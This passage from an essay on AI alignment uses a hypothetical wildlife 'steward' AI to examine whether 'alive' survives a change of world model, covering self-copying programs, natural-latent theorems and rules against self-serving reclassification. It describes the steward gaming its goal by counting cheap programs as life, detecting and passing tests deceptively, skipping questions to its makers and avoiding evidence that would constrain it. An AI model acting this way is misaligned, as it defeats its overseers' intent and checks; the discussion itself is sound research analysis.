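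Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing every byte at random took 29 million. When the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000. When they also favoured the byte value 64, which helps to place the two heads exactly one program apart, the number fell to 94,000, about 53 times fewer than interaction needed. (The paper gives a factor of 25, apparently by comparing programs with interactions, each of which involves two programs.) A replicator could therefore arise without interaction, though it still needed interaction to take over the soup. The steward could find a replicator by guessing instead of waiting for one to evolve.

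Replicators can acquire other abilities. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, used 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. They set the programs mathematical problems. A correct answer raised a program's chance of being chosen to interact from 0.3 to 1, but didn't copy the program. Copying and problem-solving evolved together. The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, and the number of solved problems fell. Later ones needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, which left room for code that solved the problems.

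### The case for calling them alive

Supporters of strong artificial life hold that a computer can contain actual life, not only a model of it. Christopher Langton, a founder of the field, wanted to build models so lifelike that they became examples of life. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, sets out Steen Rasmussen's argument that life in a computer is possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and criteria exist for separating living from non-living things. Rennard calls the belief that physical processes are computations a matter of faith. Even if that belief is true, the argument seems to prove too much, because fire is also a physical process, and the same reasoning would imply that a simulated fire is a real one.

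Agüera y Arcas makes a better argument in a book chapter, Antikythera's *Origins*, using John von Neumann's account of self-reproduction. Von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. His answer was a system with a tape of instructions, a machine A that builds whatever the tape describes, and a machine B that copies the tape. If the tape describes A and B, the whole system can reproduce. It can also evolve, because a change to the tape passes to the next generation. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, but cells work this way, with DNA as the tape, ribosomes as machine A, and the enzyme that copies DNA as machine B.

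Agüera y Arcas concludes that life is literally computation. On this functional view, what a system does matters, not what it is made of. Closer To Truth's *What Is Intelligence?* quotes the idea as "A function is what it does". A mutation can stop a BFF program from copying itself, much as disease can stop a kidney from working. The program therefore has a function in the same sense as the kidney does, although nobody designed either.

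BFF programs fit von Neumann's design only loosely. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that in von Neumann's models the replicator's layout contains the machinery that does the building. A BFF program copies its bytes but builds nothing. It relies on the interpreter, the software that carries out each instruction, which *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out is fixed. The program thus has a tape and a machine B but uses the interpreter as its machine A. A virus similarly uses a cell's ribosomes, so BFF programs are closer to viruses than to bacteria in this respect.

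### The case against

Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, argues that virtual life is no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot. Langton had asked Harnad to imagine a simulation of the whole biosphere that evolved until it contained a simulated Langton and Harnad having the same conversation in a pub. Harnad accepted that the simulation might match the real world in every detail, but denied that anything in it would be alive. It would contain symbols that people could interpret as organisms, just as they can interpret the symbols in a simulated solar system as moving planets, although nothing in it moves.

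This objection is strong against counting a simulated deer as alive, but weaker against BFF programs, because they don't represent anything. When one copies itself, the computer's memory really contains two copies. A computer can't produce a furnace's heat by describing it, but it can copy a pattern by manipulating symbols. The objection therefore applies to any metabolism that the programmers have only simulated, but not to the copying.

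Boden thinks metabolism is what matters, and distinguishes three senses of the word. In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it depends on energy, as every running program does. In a stronger sense, it must also have its own supply of energy. Some robots meet this condition, such as Grey Walter's "tortoises" of around 1950, which returned to recharge their batteries. In the strongest sense, which Boden takes to be the biologist's, an organism uses energy to build and maintain its own body. Programs don't do this. Ray treats processor time as Tierra's energy, but a program that receives more of it still relies on people to repair the chip it runs on.

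A tapeworm depends on its host and is still alive, so dependence on others doesn't by itself exclude the programs. But unlike the programs, a tapeworm uses what it takes from its host to maintain its own body. The steward therefore has a good reason to exclude the programs if it values self-maintenance, but not if it values copying with variation.

In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, Olson (1997) asks what kind of thing a supposed organism in a computer is. It can't be a pattern of information, because patterns don't grow or die. If it is a process in the computer, then an elephant's metabolism should be a living thing in addition to the elephant. Olson thinks the most defensible answer, though a strange one, is that the organism is a material object made of some of the computer's metal and silicon.

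The answer would change the steward's total. Suppose a soup contains 131,072 identical programs on a computer that runs eight at a time. The steward could count one pattern, eight running processes, or 131,072 stretches of memory. Making more copies would gain it nothing if it counted patterns, and almost nothing if it measured material objects by weight, because a memory chip weighs practically the same whatever it stores.

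### Life made to order

Most of the earlier reclassifications changed the value of things already in the reserve. The steward could then buy coal or breed viruses, but coal takes up ground and viruses need bacteria. Programs have hardly any such limits. A soup of 131,072 programs outnumbers the reserve's forty deer by more than 3,000 to one. It takes up only 8.4 megabytes, and a one-terabyte disk holds about 16 billion such programs.

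Giving programs a low weight doesn't solve the problem. If each counts for a millionth of a deer, the programs on one disk still count for about 16,000 deer. The same arithmetic applies if the steward gives programs full weight but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are alive. A steward that maximises the expected headcount could therefore replace the herd with a disk even if it is almost sure that the programs are lifeless.

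### What a copy costs

Some replicators use less energy per copy than programs do. England estimates that a dividing *E. coli* releases 1.5 billionths of a joule of heat at body temperature, or about 660 million copies per joule.

Ray's laptop executed 12 million Tierra instructions an hour, and Tierra's ancestor program needed 813 instructions for each copy after its first. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reached about 3 billion instructions a second in an experiment with Forth, and traced a BFF replicator copying itself over about 330 steps. The computers' power use isn't known, so for the programs the table combines these figures with assumed values of 50 watts for the laptop and 100 watts for the newer computer.

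| Replicator | Copies per joule | Bacterial copies for each program copy |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 660 million | – |
| Tierra's ancestor on Ray's laptop | 0.08 | About 8 billion |
| BFF replicator | 91,000 | About 7,300 |
| One-byte Forth replicator, at one instruction per copy | 30 million | About 22 |

These are rough estimates. The bacterium's figure leaves out the energy stored in the new cell, and accounting for it could lower the figure several-fold. Evolved BFF replicators often use thousands of steps instead of a few hundred, which would widen their gap. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a replicator. In the last row, copying the longer program takes more than 300 times as much energy as copying a single byte.

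A steward that counted copies and was limited only by energy would thus do better with a vat of bacteria, which its makers had already labelled as living. But programs have other advantages. At the assumed speed, one computer makes about 9 million BFF copies a second, whereas a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes needs nearly eight hours to produce that many descendants. Programs need no sugar or sterile vat, and they can stay on a disk with the power off, though dried spores come close to this. The steward can also duplicate a file instead of letting programs copy themselves. But to use as little energy per copy as the bacterium, a 100-watt computer would have to write about 4.2 terabytes of 64-byte programs a second, far more than an ordinary desktop can manage.

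### Honest and motivated reclassification

Suppose the steward announces that self-copying programs are alive. It may have concluded that a single theory of replicators explains both bacteria and programs. Adopting a new description because it is the better theory is honest reclassification. Tierra gives this conclusion some support, since parasites and resistance to them arose there as they do in nature. In motivated reclassification, the agent prefers whichever description is easiest to satisfy, so the steward would count programs as alive because it can make 9 million of them a second.

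Even an honest steward could go wrong here, because one theory may cover two things that the steward's makers wouldn't both want protected, as with ravens and language models.

The steward's behaviour afterwards may not reveal its reasons, because a steward that sincerely believes programs are alive also has good reason to fill its disks with them. A better test would be to give several copies of the steward the same evidence but tell each one a different price for making programs. Honest stewards would classify programs the same way at every price. If they called programs alive at a cent per million and lifeless at ten dollars each, the price must have influenced them.

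The makers could also look for decisions in which counting programs as alive is inconvenient. A steward that thinks programs are alive should hesitate before wiping a disk. If it includes programs in its annual total but deletes them whenever it needs space, it isn't treating them as living things. It should also accept corrections that reduce the total, and a program that Knierim and colleagues found would be a good test of this. The program is mostly two alternating byte values, with a four-byte copying routine near the start. Each copy shifts everything by two places. The alternating pattern looks the same after the shift, so 56 of the 64 bytes match and the program passes as a replicator. But the copying routine shifts too, and after enough generations it breaks. An honest steward that learned this would stop counting such programs as replicators.

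Even very simple programs can adapt to how they are measured. In one experiment, Cicala and colleagues reduced a program's chance of interacting according to how many steps it took to solve its problem. Programs evolved that could distinguish this test from an ordinary interaction and ran less code during the test. They still had to give the right answers, so they were saving steps rather than cheating. These 32-byte programs are far simpler than an AI agent and had no motive, but selection on a measured quantity was enough to make them behave differently under test.

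The steward's makers could produce a similar effect unintentionally if they trained it by rewarding a high total. Training would favour descriptions of life that are easy to satisfy, and the steward might sincerely believe the one it ended up with. If researchers varied how hard each description was to satisfy only after training, they could miss the problem, because the preference would already be fixed. They would have to train separate copies at different levels of difficulty and compare what each came to count as alive. They would also have to keep the steward from recognising the comparison as a test, since otherwise it could give the same answer at every level until the test was over.

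## A theorem about which concepts survive a change of model

An honest steward that adopts a new world model needs to know whether the model still contains enough information to pick out the things it used to call alive. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that, for some concepts, every good new model contains enough information to do this. "Alive" comes close to being one of these concepts for deer, but much less so for viruses and frozen worms.

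### Two models with the same predictions

The proof concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, or latents, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of observations, but their hidden variables may have nothing obvious in common. In the steward's case, Alice has the old model and Bob has the new one. The question is when someone who knew Bob's hidden variables could calculate Alice's.

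The answer depends on two properties. The first is mediation. A variable mediates between the parts if they are independent for anyone who knows its value. Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls help to predict the other 500 because they show how the die is loaded. They would not help someone who knew the loading, so the loading mediates between the two sets of rolls.

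A variable is redundant if each part alone reveals it. In a photograph of a red bicycle, almost any small patch of the frame shows that the bicycle is red.

A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Any chunk with enough molecules gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Temperature is also a mediator, because collisions quickly scramble almost everything else, and someone who knows the temperature can't use the molecules in one chunk to predict those in a distant chunk.

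### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 states that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose you can find the temperature of a gas from either of two chunks of it. If one chunk is at 20 °C, so is the other, which means the chunks are correlated. A mediator has to account for every correlation between them. If it didn't determine the temperature, one chunk would still help to predict the other, so it wouldn't be a mediator.

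This helps explain why de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent had a good translation available. A quantum model that accounts for two parts of a room being equally warm must contain the temperature in some form, even if it has no clearly defined atoms.

Real variables meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has a version with errors, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant variable. Then

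*H*(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the average uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ. On the right, ε_med measures how much correlation the mediator leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing only one part. If the two parts leave different amounts of uncertainty, the bound can use their sum instead of twice the larger.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side won the first, except when the coin is almost fair, and is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The bias mediates perfectly, because the two batches are independent once it is known. The theorem therefore guarantees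 that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's winner. That limit counts an error of 0.058 bits for each batch, but the first batch determines its own winner with certainty, so adding the actual errors lowers the limit to 0.058 bits.

Theorem 2 covers what Alice can guarantee without knowing which hidden variables Bob will use. It assumes her variable is a mediator. Every mediator Bob might choose then determines her variable if and only if her variable is also redundant, which makes it a natural latent.

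The "if" direction follows from Theorem 1. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his hidden variable. It mediates trivially, because someone who knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. If Bob's variable determines Alice's, then *X*₁ alone determines hers. The same argument works for *X*₂, so her variable is redundant.

This second half of the proof doesn't use the assumption that Alice's variable mediates, so redundancy alone makes a concept safe to carry over. This helps the steward, because "alive" is a poor mediator. As a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, the assumption instead rules out trivial variables. Without it, Alice's variable could be a constant, which every model determines because it contains no information.

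### Two samples from one deer

Suppose a robot takes two small tissue samples from each organism in the reserve, such as one from a deer's ear and one from its flank. Either sample usually shows whether the deer is alive, because the cells of a living deer use oxygen and those of a long-dead one don't. "Alive" is therefore nearly redundant across the two samples.

The two samples have much more in common than being alive, so "alive" isn't a mediator. If one contains deer DNA, so does the other. In a reserve with 1,000 equally common species, the species alone accounts for about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) of correlation that "alive" leaves unexplained. The individual's genome accounts for more. A natural latent over the two samples would be something like "which organism this is, and what condition it is in".

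Theorem 1 implies that the concept "alive" can still survive a change of model. Any new model that accounts for the correlation between the samples determines, to some accuracy, whether the deer is alive. This holds whether the model describes the deer as molecules, energy flow or information.

The theorem would have helped even the steward built in 1820 to value vital force. If each sample showed whether an animal had vital force according to the old model, then a chemical model of the samples also determines whether it did. The steward went wrong because its utility function counted the force itself rather than the difference the samples revealed.

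How much the new model must preserve depends on how reliable the samples are. Suppose half of the sampled organisms are alive, so that the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. If a sample is wrong with probability *p* in either direction, the uncertainty after seeing it is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*)

The last column of the table doubles this figure, as the theorem requires for a new model that explains all the correlation.

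| How often one sample is wrong | Bits of uncertainty after one sample | Most that can remain in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 1 |

At an error rate of 1%, which might come from animals that died minutes earlier and whose cells are still working, the new model must contain most of the answer. At 10% the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and from about 11% it guarantees nothing at all.

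These are upper limits, and a new model could do much better by combining evidence from both samples. But a model that used the first sample as its hidden variable would do no better than that sample, so at an error rate of 1% it would leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty.

The figures are also averages, so they don't show how the uncertainty is spread across organisms. An average of 0.16 bits could mean a 2.4% chance of error about every organism, or certainty about 84% of organisms and no idea about the other 16%. The steward could tolerate a small chance of error about each deer, but not complete ignorance about every member of some kind.

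### Why borderline cases do badly

If the robot samples a frozen worm in two places, neither sample uses oxygen, whether or not the worm would revive. If half of such worms revive and the samples contain no other clue, each sample leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether this one would. The steward could reduce this uncertainty by thawing the samples and checking whether the cells start working again.

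The theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions, but their predictions may differ about what happens when a frozen worm is warmed. In an old model where frozen animals are dead, the worm stays still, while in the new one it may crawl away. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the experiment that would settle whether the frozen worm is alive.

A virus is a harder case because no experiment would settle whether it is alive. Suppose the robot separates a virus particle into its protein coat and its genes. The new model might predict everything about both, including which cells the coat can attach to and which proteins the genes encode. The steward still couldn't tell from either part whether the virus is alive if its old model had no definite answer for viruses.

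The old model might have had a definite answer. If it counted only things made of cells as alive, one could tell from either part of the virus that the particle isn't alive, and the new model would determine the same answer. The theorem would then preserve the old rule, including any mistake in it. But it can't help the steward choose among the rules Armstrong's account leaves open, since all of them fit the original examples.

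Identifying a condition in one organism also doesn't define a whole category. Wentworth and Lorell's post *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Similarly, two samples from a deer reveal a condition of the deer, and two from an oak do the same for the oak, but this doesn't establish that the conditions are the same. The steward's makers labelled the deer and the oak "living", and the theorem takes that label as given.

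### Noise and degrees of life

Later work shows why the approximate version of the theorem matters. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two readings that both report the same coin toss, except that 1% of the time a fresh toss replaces the second reading. The readings still share 0.955 bits of information, but no variable except a constant can be worked out with certainty from the first reading alone and also from the second alone, because every combination of readings is possible. Tissue samples that are sometimes wrong have the same problem, so the exact theorem can't guarantee that "alive" survives a change of model, even for deer.

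Quantities are harder to share than yes-or-no facts. In an example from *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), Alice and Bob each roll the same loaded die many times to estimate its bias. Bob's rolls would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate. This would give her ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the bias, however many rolls she already has. So she never gets all of the shared quantity from her own rolls. The essay calls the missing part a remainder, and concludes that an AI's version of a shared concept will have a remainder relative to the human version.

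A yes-or-no concept can largely avoid this, since the uncertainty about "alive" falls towards zero as the samples improve. If the steward's makers believed, like Daniel McShea, that things are alive to different degrees, an exact degree of life would be harder to carry over, though they could ask for less precision. The essay's exact formulas apply only to variables that follow bell curves, and the *Introduction* to the same series accepts that real-world variables don't, even approximately. But the die example doesn't involve a bell curve, which suggests that the half-bit isn't limited to bell curves.

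A related question is whether a sharp concept can replace a fuzzy one. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up and skin gets goose pimples when the room is cold. The temperature explains why the two go together, but neither shows exactly what the temperature is. If both happen below about the same temperature, though, either one shows whether the room is colder than that. Wentworth and Lorell claimed in *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural* (2025) that a sharper variable like this exists whenever a fuzzy one is close to natural, but readers found a flaw in the proof.

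*Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presents a new proof, produced with language models and checked by computer. The proof shows that the sharper variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the fuzzy one. Readers have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest the true value is about 2. With a factor of 96, a fuzzy concept with a total error of 0.01 bits could have a sharp replacement with an error of 0.96 bits, so the result isn't yet much use to an engineer. It also requires a concept that nearly mediates, so it would apply to "which organism, and in what condition", but not to "alive" alone.

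### When the two models don't quite agree

The theorem requires the old and new models to agree only about the two chosen parts. This can hold even though agents usually adopt a new model because it predicts better. For example, a steward that learns about quarks can go on making the same predictions about deer tissue.

Even so, two models that nearly agree can have very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their models are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty, and each meets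 the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

One reader doubted that this is a defect, because a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts completely. For example, a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly make scientists reorganise everything they know about the brain. That seems right about good reasoning, but it doesn't help the steward's makers, who want to know in advance whether "alive" will survive.

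Wentworth and Lorell later proved a limit on how far the concepts can diverge if both agents construct them in one particular way. The limit weakens as the number of observed parts grows. They also have a version of the theory that requires only near agreement. It is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting from every hypothesis a computer could express.

The models must also agree on what the parts are. "Two samples from one organism" already uses the concept of an organism, which the new model may lack. The makers could define the samples by what the robot does, such as inserting two needles ten centimetres apart. This would work for a deer, but not for a bacterium or two mice sleeping against each other.

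### Computing a concept and valuing it

The theorem applies to all of a new model's hidden variables together, not to any single quantity that the agent decides to call life. It doesn't protect a steward that adopts Chaisson's power per kilogram as its measure of life, because that number doesn't explain why two samples share a genome. The steward's whole model may still determine which deer are alive, but its utility function doesn't use that information and favours fan heaters, which use more power per kilogram than deer.

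Theorem 1 also gives no method for finding the old concept in the new model, though it can show that a translation exists. De Blanc's matching method searches for a translation, but with no assurance that a good one exists. Wentworth's yearly review, *The Plan* (2025), describes natural latents as a foothold. They show which information a model has to carry, but much less about how the model will represent it.

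Wentworth hopes researchers will eventually be able to look through an AI's internal concepts, find a suitable one and make it the AI's goal. This approach is attractive, according to *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), because people's values concern hidden variables in their own world models. For the steward's makers, "deer" is one of those variables.

A commenter on *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness may depend on the kind of mind that uses them, so an AI might have no natural use for them. The commenter also argued that connecting an AI to the right concept wouldn't settle how its values would develop as it became smarter. The first objection seems weaker for "alive" than for "love", because any observer with the right instruments can test tissue samples for life. The second applies to both concepts, since a steward could know exactly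 which deer are alive and still decide, after more reflection, that programs matter more.

According to *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural* (2026), a rival theory called condensation addresses when agents will actually use the same hidden variables. That is closer to what the makers need, but an agent can use a concept for prediction without valuing it. For example, a poacher needs to know which deer are alive but doesn't value their lives.

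### An agent that changes the odds

The theorem's errors are averages over what the agent is likely to observe, which a powerful agent can change. Suppose one organism in a thousand in the reserve is a borderline case, and either sample leaves one bit of uncertainty about each borderline case and none about the rest. Each sample then leaves an average of 0.001 bits per organism. The new model can leave at most 0.002, so by this measure "alive" carries over almost perfectly.

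The steward then fills its disks with self-copying programs until 99 of every 100 things it might examine are borderline cases. If their parts reveal no more about whether they are alive, the average rises to 0.99 bits per sample. The limit becomes 1.98 bits, which guarantees nothing because a yes-or-no question can have at most 1 bit of uncertainty. The steward has used the theorem correctly and made no mistake about any deer, but the guarantee applied to the reserve as it was before the steward replaced most of it.

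The makers could require a concept to pass the test on deer alone and on programs alone, not only on the average of everything in the reserve. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that a variable is a natural latent for each ingredient of a mixture if it remains one however the proportions change. "Alive" would fail as soon as the makers tried it on the programs, so they would at least learn of the problem before the steward bought the disks. But they could run this check only on kinds of things they had already thought of, and the steward might invent others.

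## Rules to keep an agent from reclassifying in its own favour

Besides testing the steward's concept of "alive", its makers can tell it in advance what to do when its value splinters, meaning that several natural ways of extending the value disagree. A good rule would protect what the makers cared about even if the steward had a motive to prefer the extension that is easiest to satisfy. Applying each proposed rule to the same decision makes the rules easier to compare.

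### One decision, three readings

Suppose the steward has money for one project. It can protect a marsh, breed phages (viruses that infect bacteria) in a vat, or run self-copying programs on a computer. Its new model allows three readings of "living", and a project's score can depend on the reading. The numbers are illustrative, and the marsh scores the same on every reading to keep the arithmetic simple.

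| Reading of "living" | Marsh | Phages | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular organisms | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Biological replicators | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Anything that copies itself | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |

The phages' 5 points on the first reading come from the bacteria they grow in. No project beats another on every reading, so the steward needs a way to combine the scores. Four simple rules lead to three different choices:

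| Rule | Marsh | Phages | Programs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three readings | 100 | 268 | 3,333 | Programs |
| Best worst case | 100 | 5 | 0 | Marsh |
| Average after rescaling | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 | Marsh |
| Best worst case after rescaling | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | Phages |

The programs have the highest average because of one large number, the 10,000 they get under the third reading. Giving that reading less weight hardly helps. The programs beat the marsh if the steward's credence, or degree of belief, in that reading is above 1%, because 1% of 10,000 is 100. Above 4%, they also beat the phages, whatever the steward thinks of the other two readings. The steward can also raise the 10,000 by buying more disks.

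The second rule is to pick the project whose lowest score is highest. This protects the marsh however many disks the steward buys, but it ignores all the other scores. Suppose a second marsh scored 99 on the first reading and 400 on the other two. The steward would still have to choose the first marsh, giving up 300 points on each of two readings to gain one point on the third. The rule also fails if even a single absurd reading counts nothing in the reserve as alive, because every project's lowest score is then 0 and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

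Both rules assume that a point is worth the same on every reading, but a point for a program may be worth less than a point for a bacterium. One remedy is to rescale each reading so that its best project scores 1. The marsh then scores 1, 0.25 and 0.01 on the three readings, the phages score 0.05, 1 and 0.04, and the programs score 0, 0 and 1. The marsh now has the highest average, but the phages have the best worst case, so the outcome depends on how the steward compares the readings.

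Rescaling also makes the choice depend on projects that the steward rejects. If the steward has no computer, the phages become the best project on the third reading, and the marsh's score on that reading rises from 0.01 to 0.25. The rescaled average now chooses the phages (0.68 against 0.50), and the rescaled worst case chooses the marsh (0.25 against 0.05). Both choices have changed, even though neither rule had chosen the computer programs. A steward that wanted to breed phages could therefore make the average choose them by leaving the computer off the list, or make the worst-case rule choose them by adding it.

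The steward could also add readings. Suppose it splits "anything that copies itself" into two readings, one for programs that copy themselves and one for any file that a computer copies, and both give the same scores as the original reading. The rescaled average over four readings is then 0.50 for the programs, 0.32 for the marsh and 0.28 for the phages. The split changes the decision without changing anything in the reserve, like the second heater in de Blanc's method.

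Voting avoids the need for a common scale. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a parliamentary approach to aligning AI. In a moral parliament, as philosophers usually describe it, each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose the three readings had equal numbers of delegates, who voted on two projects at a time without bargaining. The phages would then beat each of the other projects by two to one. Bargaining might produce something better. The delegates for the third reading could support the marsh in return for a small computer in the office, which would cost very little. But splitting a reading in two would again affect the result, unless the halves had to share the original reading's seats.

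Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that some values have no common measure, which would make the search for correct weights hopeless. An agent can keep a list of the options that no other option beats on every count, but to act it must weigh them, pick one arbitrarily or ask somebody. Liberty and equality may have no common measure, but this view seems too pessimistic about the steward. The steward's three readings are guesses about what one group of people meant, and those people could probably rule out at least one.

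### Asking people

Armstrong suggests that an agent ask for guidance when its value splinters. People have limited time to answer questions, and an answer is most useful at that point. In the example, one answer would settle the matter.

But a steward that averages the readings has little reason to ask. Without an answer, it runs the programs and expects 3,333 points. With a reliable answer, it would choose the best project on the correct reading and expect (100 + 400 + 10,000)/3 = 3,500 points, only 5% more. If waiting for a reply would lower its score by more than about 5%, it will act first. If the programs were worth a million points, an answer would add only 0.05%. The steward's reason to ask shrinks as programs become cheaper, so its makers would have to require it to ask.

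The wording of the question matters too. "May I protect 10,000 lineages that reproduce without help?" and "May I fill a disk with copies of a 64-byte file?" could describe the same project. Spizzirri describes a subtler problem with consent. An AI assistant that must get its users' approval may build up so much trust that they approve, perhaps not freely, things they would once have refused. After ten good years in the reserve, the steward's makers might approve whatever it proposes.

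Spizzirri also objects that asking about every decision doesn't scale. The problem is less serious if one answer covers many decisions, as an answer about self-copying programs would.

A harder problem is that the makers may not have an answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't spelled out from preferences they haven't yet formed. Asking more questions helps only with the first kind. For the second, people have to work out a view, and *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how philosophers do this. They adjust their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. The essay compares this with the problem of applying a concept outside the range of cases it was learned from, but also notes that philosophers can settle on different ways of making the two fit. The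 steward's makers might also reach different answers, and the steward would then need a rule for combining them.

### Caution that grows with the disagreement

Armstrong also proposes that an agent become cautious when its value splinters, and very cautious when it splinters a lot. One simple way to build this is to mix the first two rules:

(1−*c*) × average + *c* × worst case

Here *c* rises from 0 to 1 as the readings diverge. The marsh scores 100 whatever *c* is, and the programs score (1−*c*) × 3,333. The steward therefore protects the marsh only if *c* is above 0.97, so being half cautious (*c* = 0.5) leads to the same decision as not being cautious. If the programs were worth a million points, *c* would have to be above 0.9997.

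A cautious steward could also do harm by waiting. If it stopped the pumps while its makers debated viruses, the marsh might dry out. It needs a default, such as continuing last month's work, and somebody has to judge whether that work was acceptable.

The best objection to such a rule is that a steward that loses some of its freedom whenever its value splinters has a reason to avoid learning anything that would splinter it. It might choose not to use a microscope, for example. The makers could instead have a separate program watch for changes in the steward's model, but a concept can fail without any such change. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may mislabel the first white cat it sees, even though its model has not changed.

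### Rewarding likeness to the training world

An agent that learns a value from examples has no reason to care about features that all the examples share. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns to tell happy people from sad ones and then replaces people with cheerful humanoid robots. All of its examples were human, so it never learned that being human mattered.

Armstrong's remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for keeping the world similar to the one it was trained in. In one version, a state *e* has the value

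*R*(*e*) + α ln *Q*(*e*)

where *R* is the learned value, *Q*(*e*) is how probable *e* was in the training world, and α sets the strength of the reward. The logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number, so strange states incur a penalty.

Suppose the probability in the training world was 1 in 100 for a reserve with a healthy marsh and 1 in a trillion for one with a disk full of programs. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 23. If *R* is the simple average, the programs score 3,233 points more than the marsh, so α must be at least 140 to save the marsh. But if dried-out marshes were three times as common as healthy ones in the training world, that α would give a healthy marsh a penalty about 154 points larger than a dried-out one. This is more than the marsh is worth, so the steward would let it dry out.

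Armstrong considers the basic version almost certainly too restrictive, since even a later date makes the world unlike the training examples. The makers could let chosen features, such as the date, vary without penalty. They could also add examples of robots labelled as wrong. Both changes require them to know which features matter. If an AI learned to drive from airport trips in yellow taxis, and every passenger survived, it could not tell from likeness to those trips alone that survival matters more than the taxis' colour.

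### Keeping the everyday concept

Demski and Garrabrant observe in *Embedded Agency* that people don't define their values at the level of physics. This suggests another approach, in which the steward keeps its everyday model of frogs, reeds and machines alongside the finer one. It would use the finer model to predict the results of its actions and the everyday model to judge those results. In the everyday model, a marsh is full of living things, a vat of phages is cloudy water and a computer is a machine. The steward would protect the marsh without having to combine any readings.

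Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends a similar idea with an example about heat. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair that the universe contains only particles and no warmth, but that would follow only if a thing had to be a basic ingredient of the universe to be valuable. The article recommends letting the value of a thing pass, by default, to whatever it turns out to consist of. By that rule, a deer doesn't lose value when an agent learns that it is made of molecules.

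Arbital accepts that logic alone can't establish this default. An agent that has stopped valuing warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles, and neither has a reason to change. The argument is meant for people who haven't yet decided. It wouldn't persuade a steward that had already concluded nothing is alive, so its makers would need to build in the default beforehand.

The default needs an exception for mistaken theories. People once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. If they had decided that caloric was what made warmth good, then on learning that it didn't exist, they shouldn't have switched to valuing the next most similar thing, perhaps electricity. Arbital suggests that they go back to their original feelings about warmth and start again from there. The steward built in 1820 could likewise go back to its labelled examples.

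This works less well when one concept turns out to cover two things, as "jade" did. Arbital's example is "heat", a word people use for both chilli peppers and fireplaces. Arbital calls this a more complicated rescue and gives no general method for it. One reader asked whether you should bring someone lemonade if they want orange juice and there is none. The steward has the same problem with viruses, since the closest match to an old concept may not be what its makers want.

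Keeping the everyday concept seems the best of these rules for ordinary decisions, but that concept is based on how things look and behave. A steward that can arrange molecules could build artificial frogs that are indistinguishable from real ones in the everyday model. The steward could detect the difference with its finer model, but only if its makers gave it a rule for when that model takes precedence over the everyday one. To write that rule, the makers would have to decide which differences matter, and they would face the same borderline cases again.

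### Whether a program could extend the concept by itself

Ideally, a program would use the old labels to work out where "living" belongs in the steward's new model. Some researchers argue that no program can do this automatically and safely from a narrow set of examples.

Their argument starts with a question such as "Is this alive?" and a set of easy cases that people always answer correctly. It assumes that every case has a right answer. The program must find a reporter, a function that reads the answer off the new model's internal calculations, and the reporter must meet two conditions:

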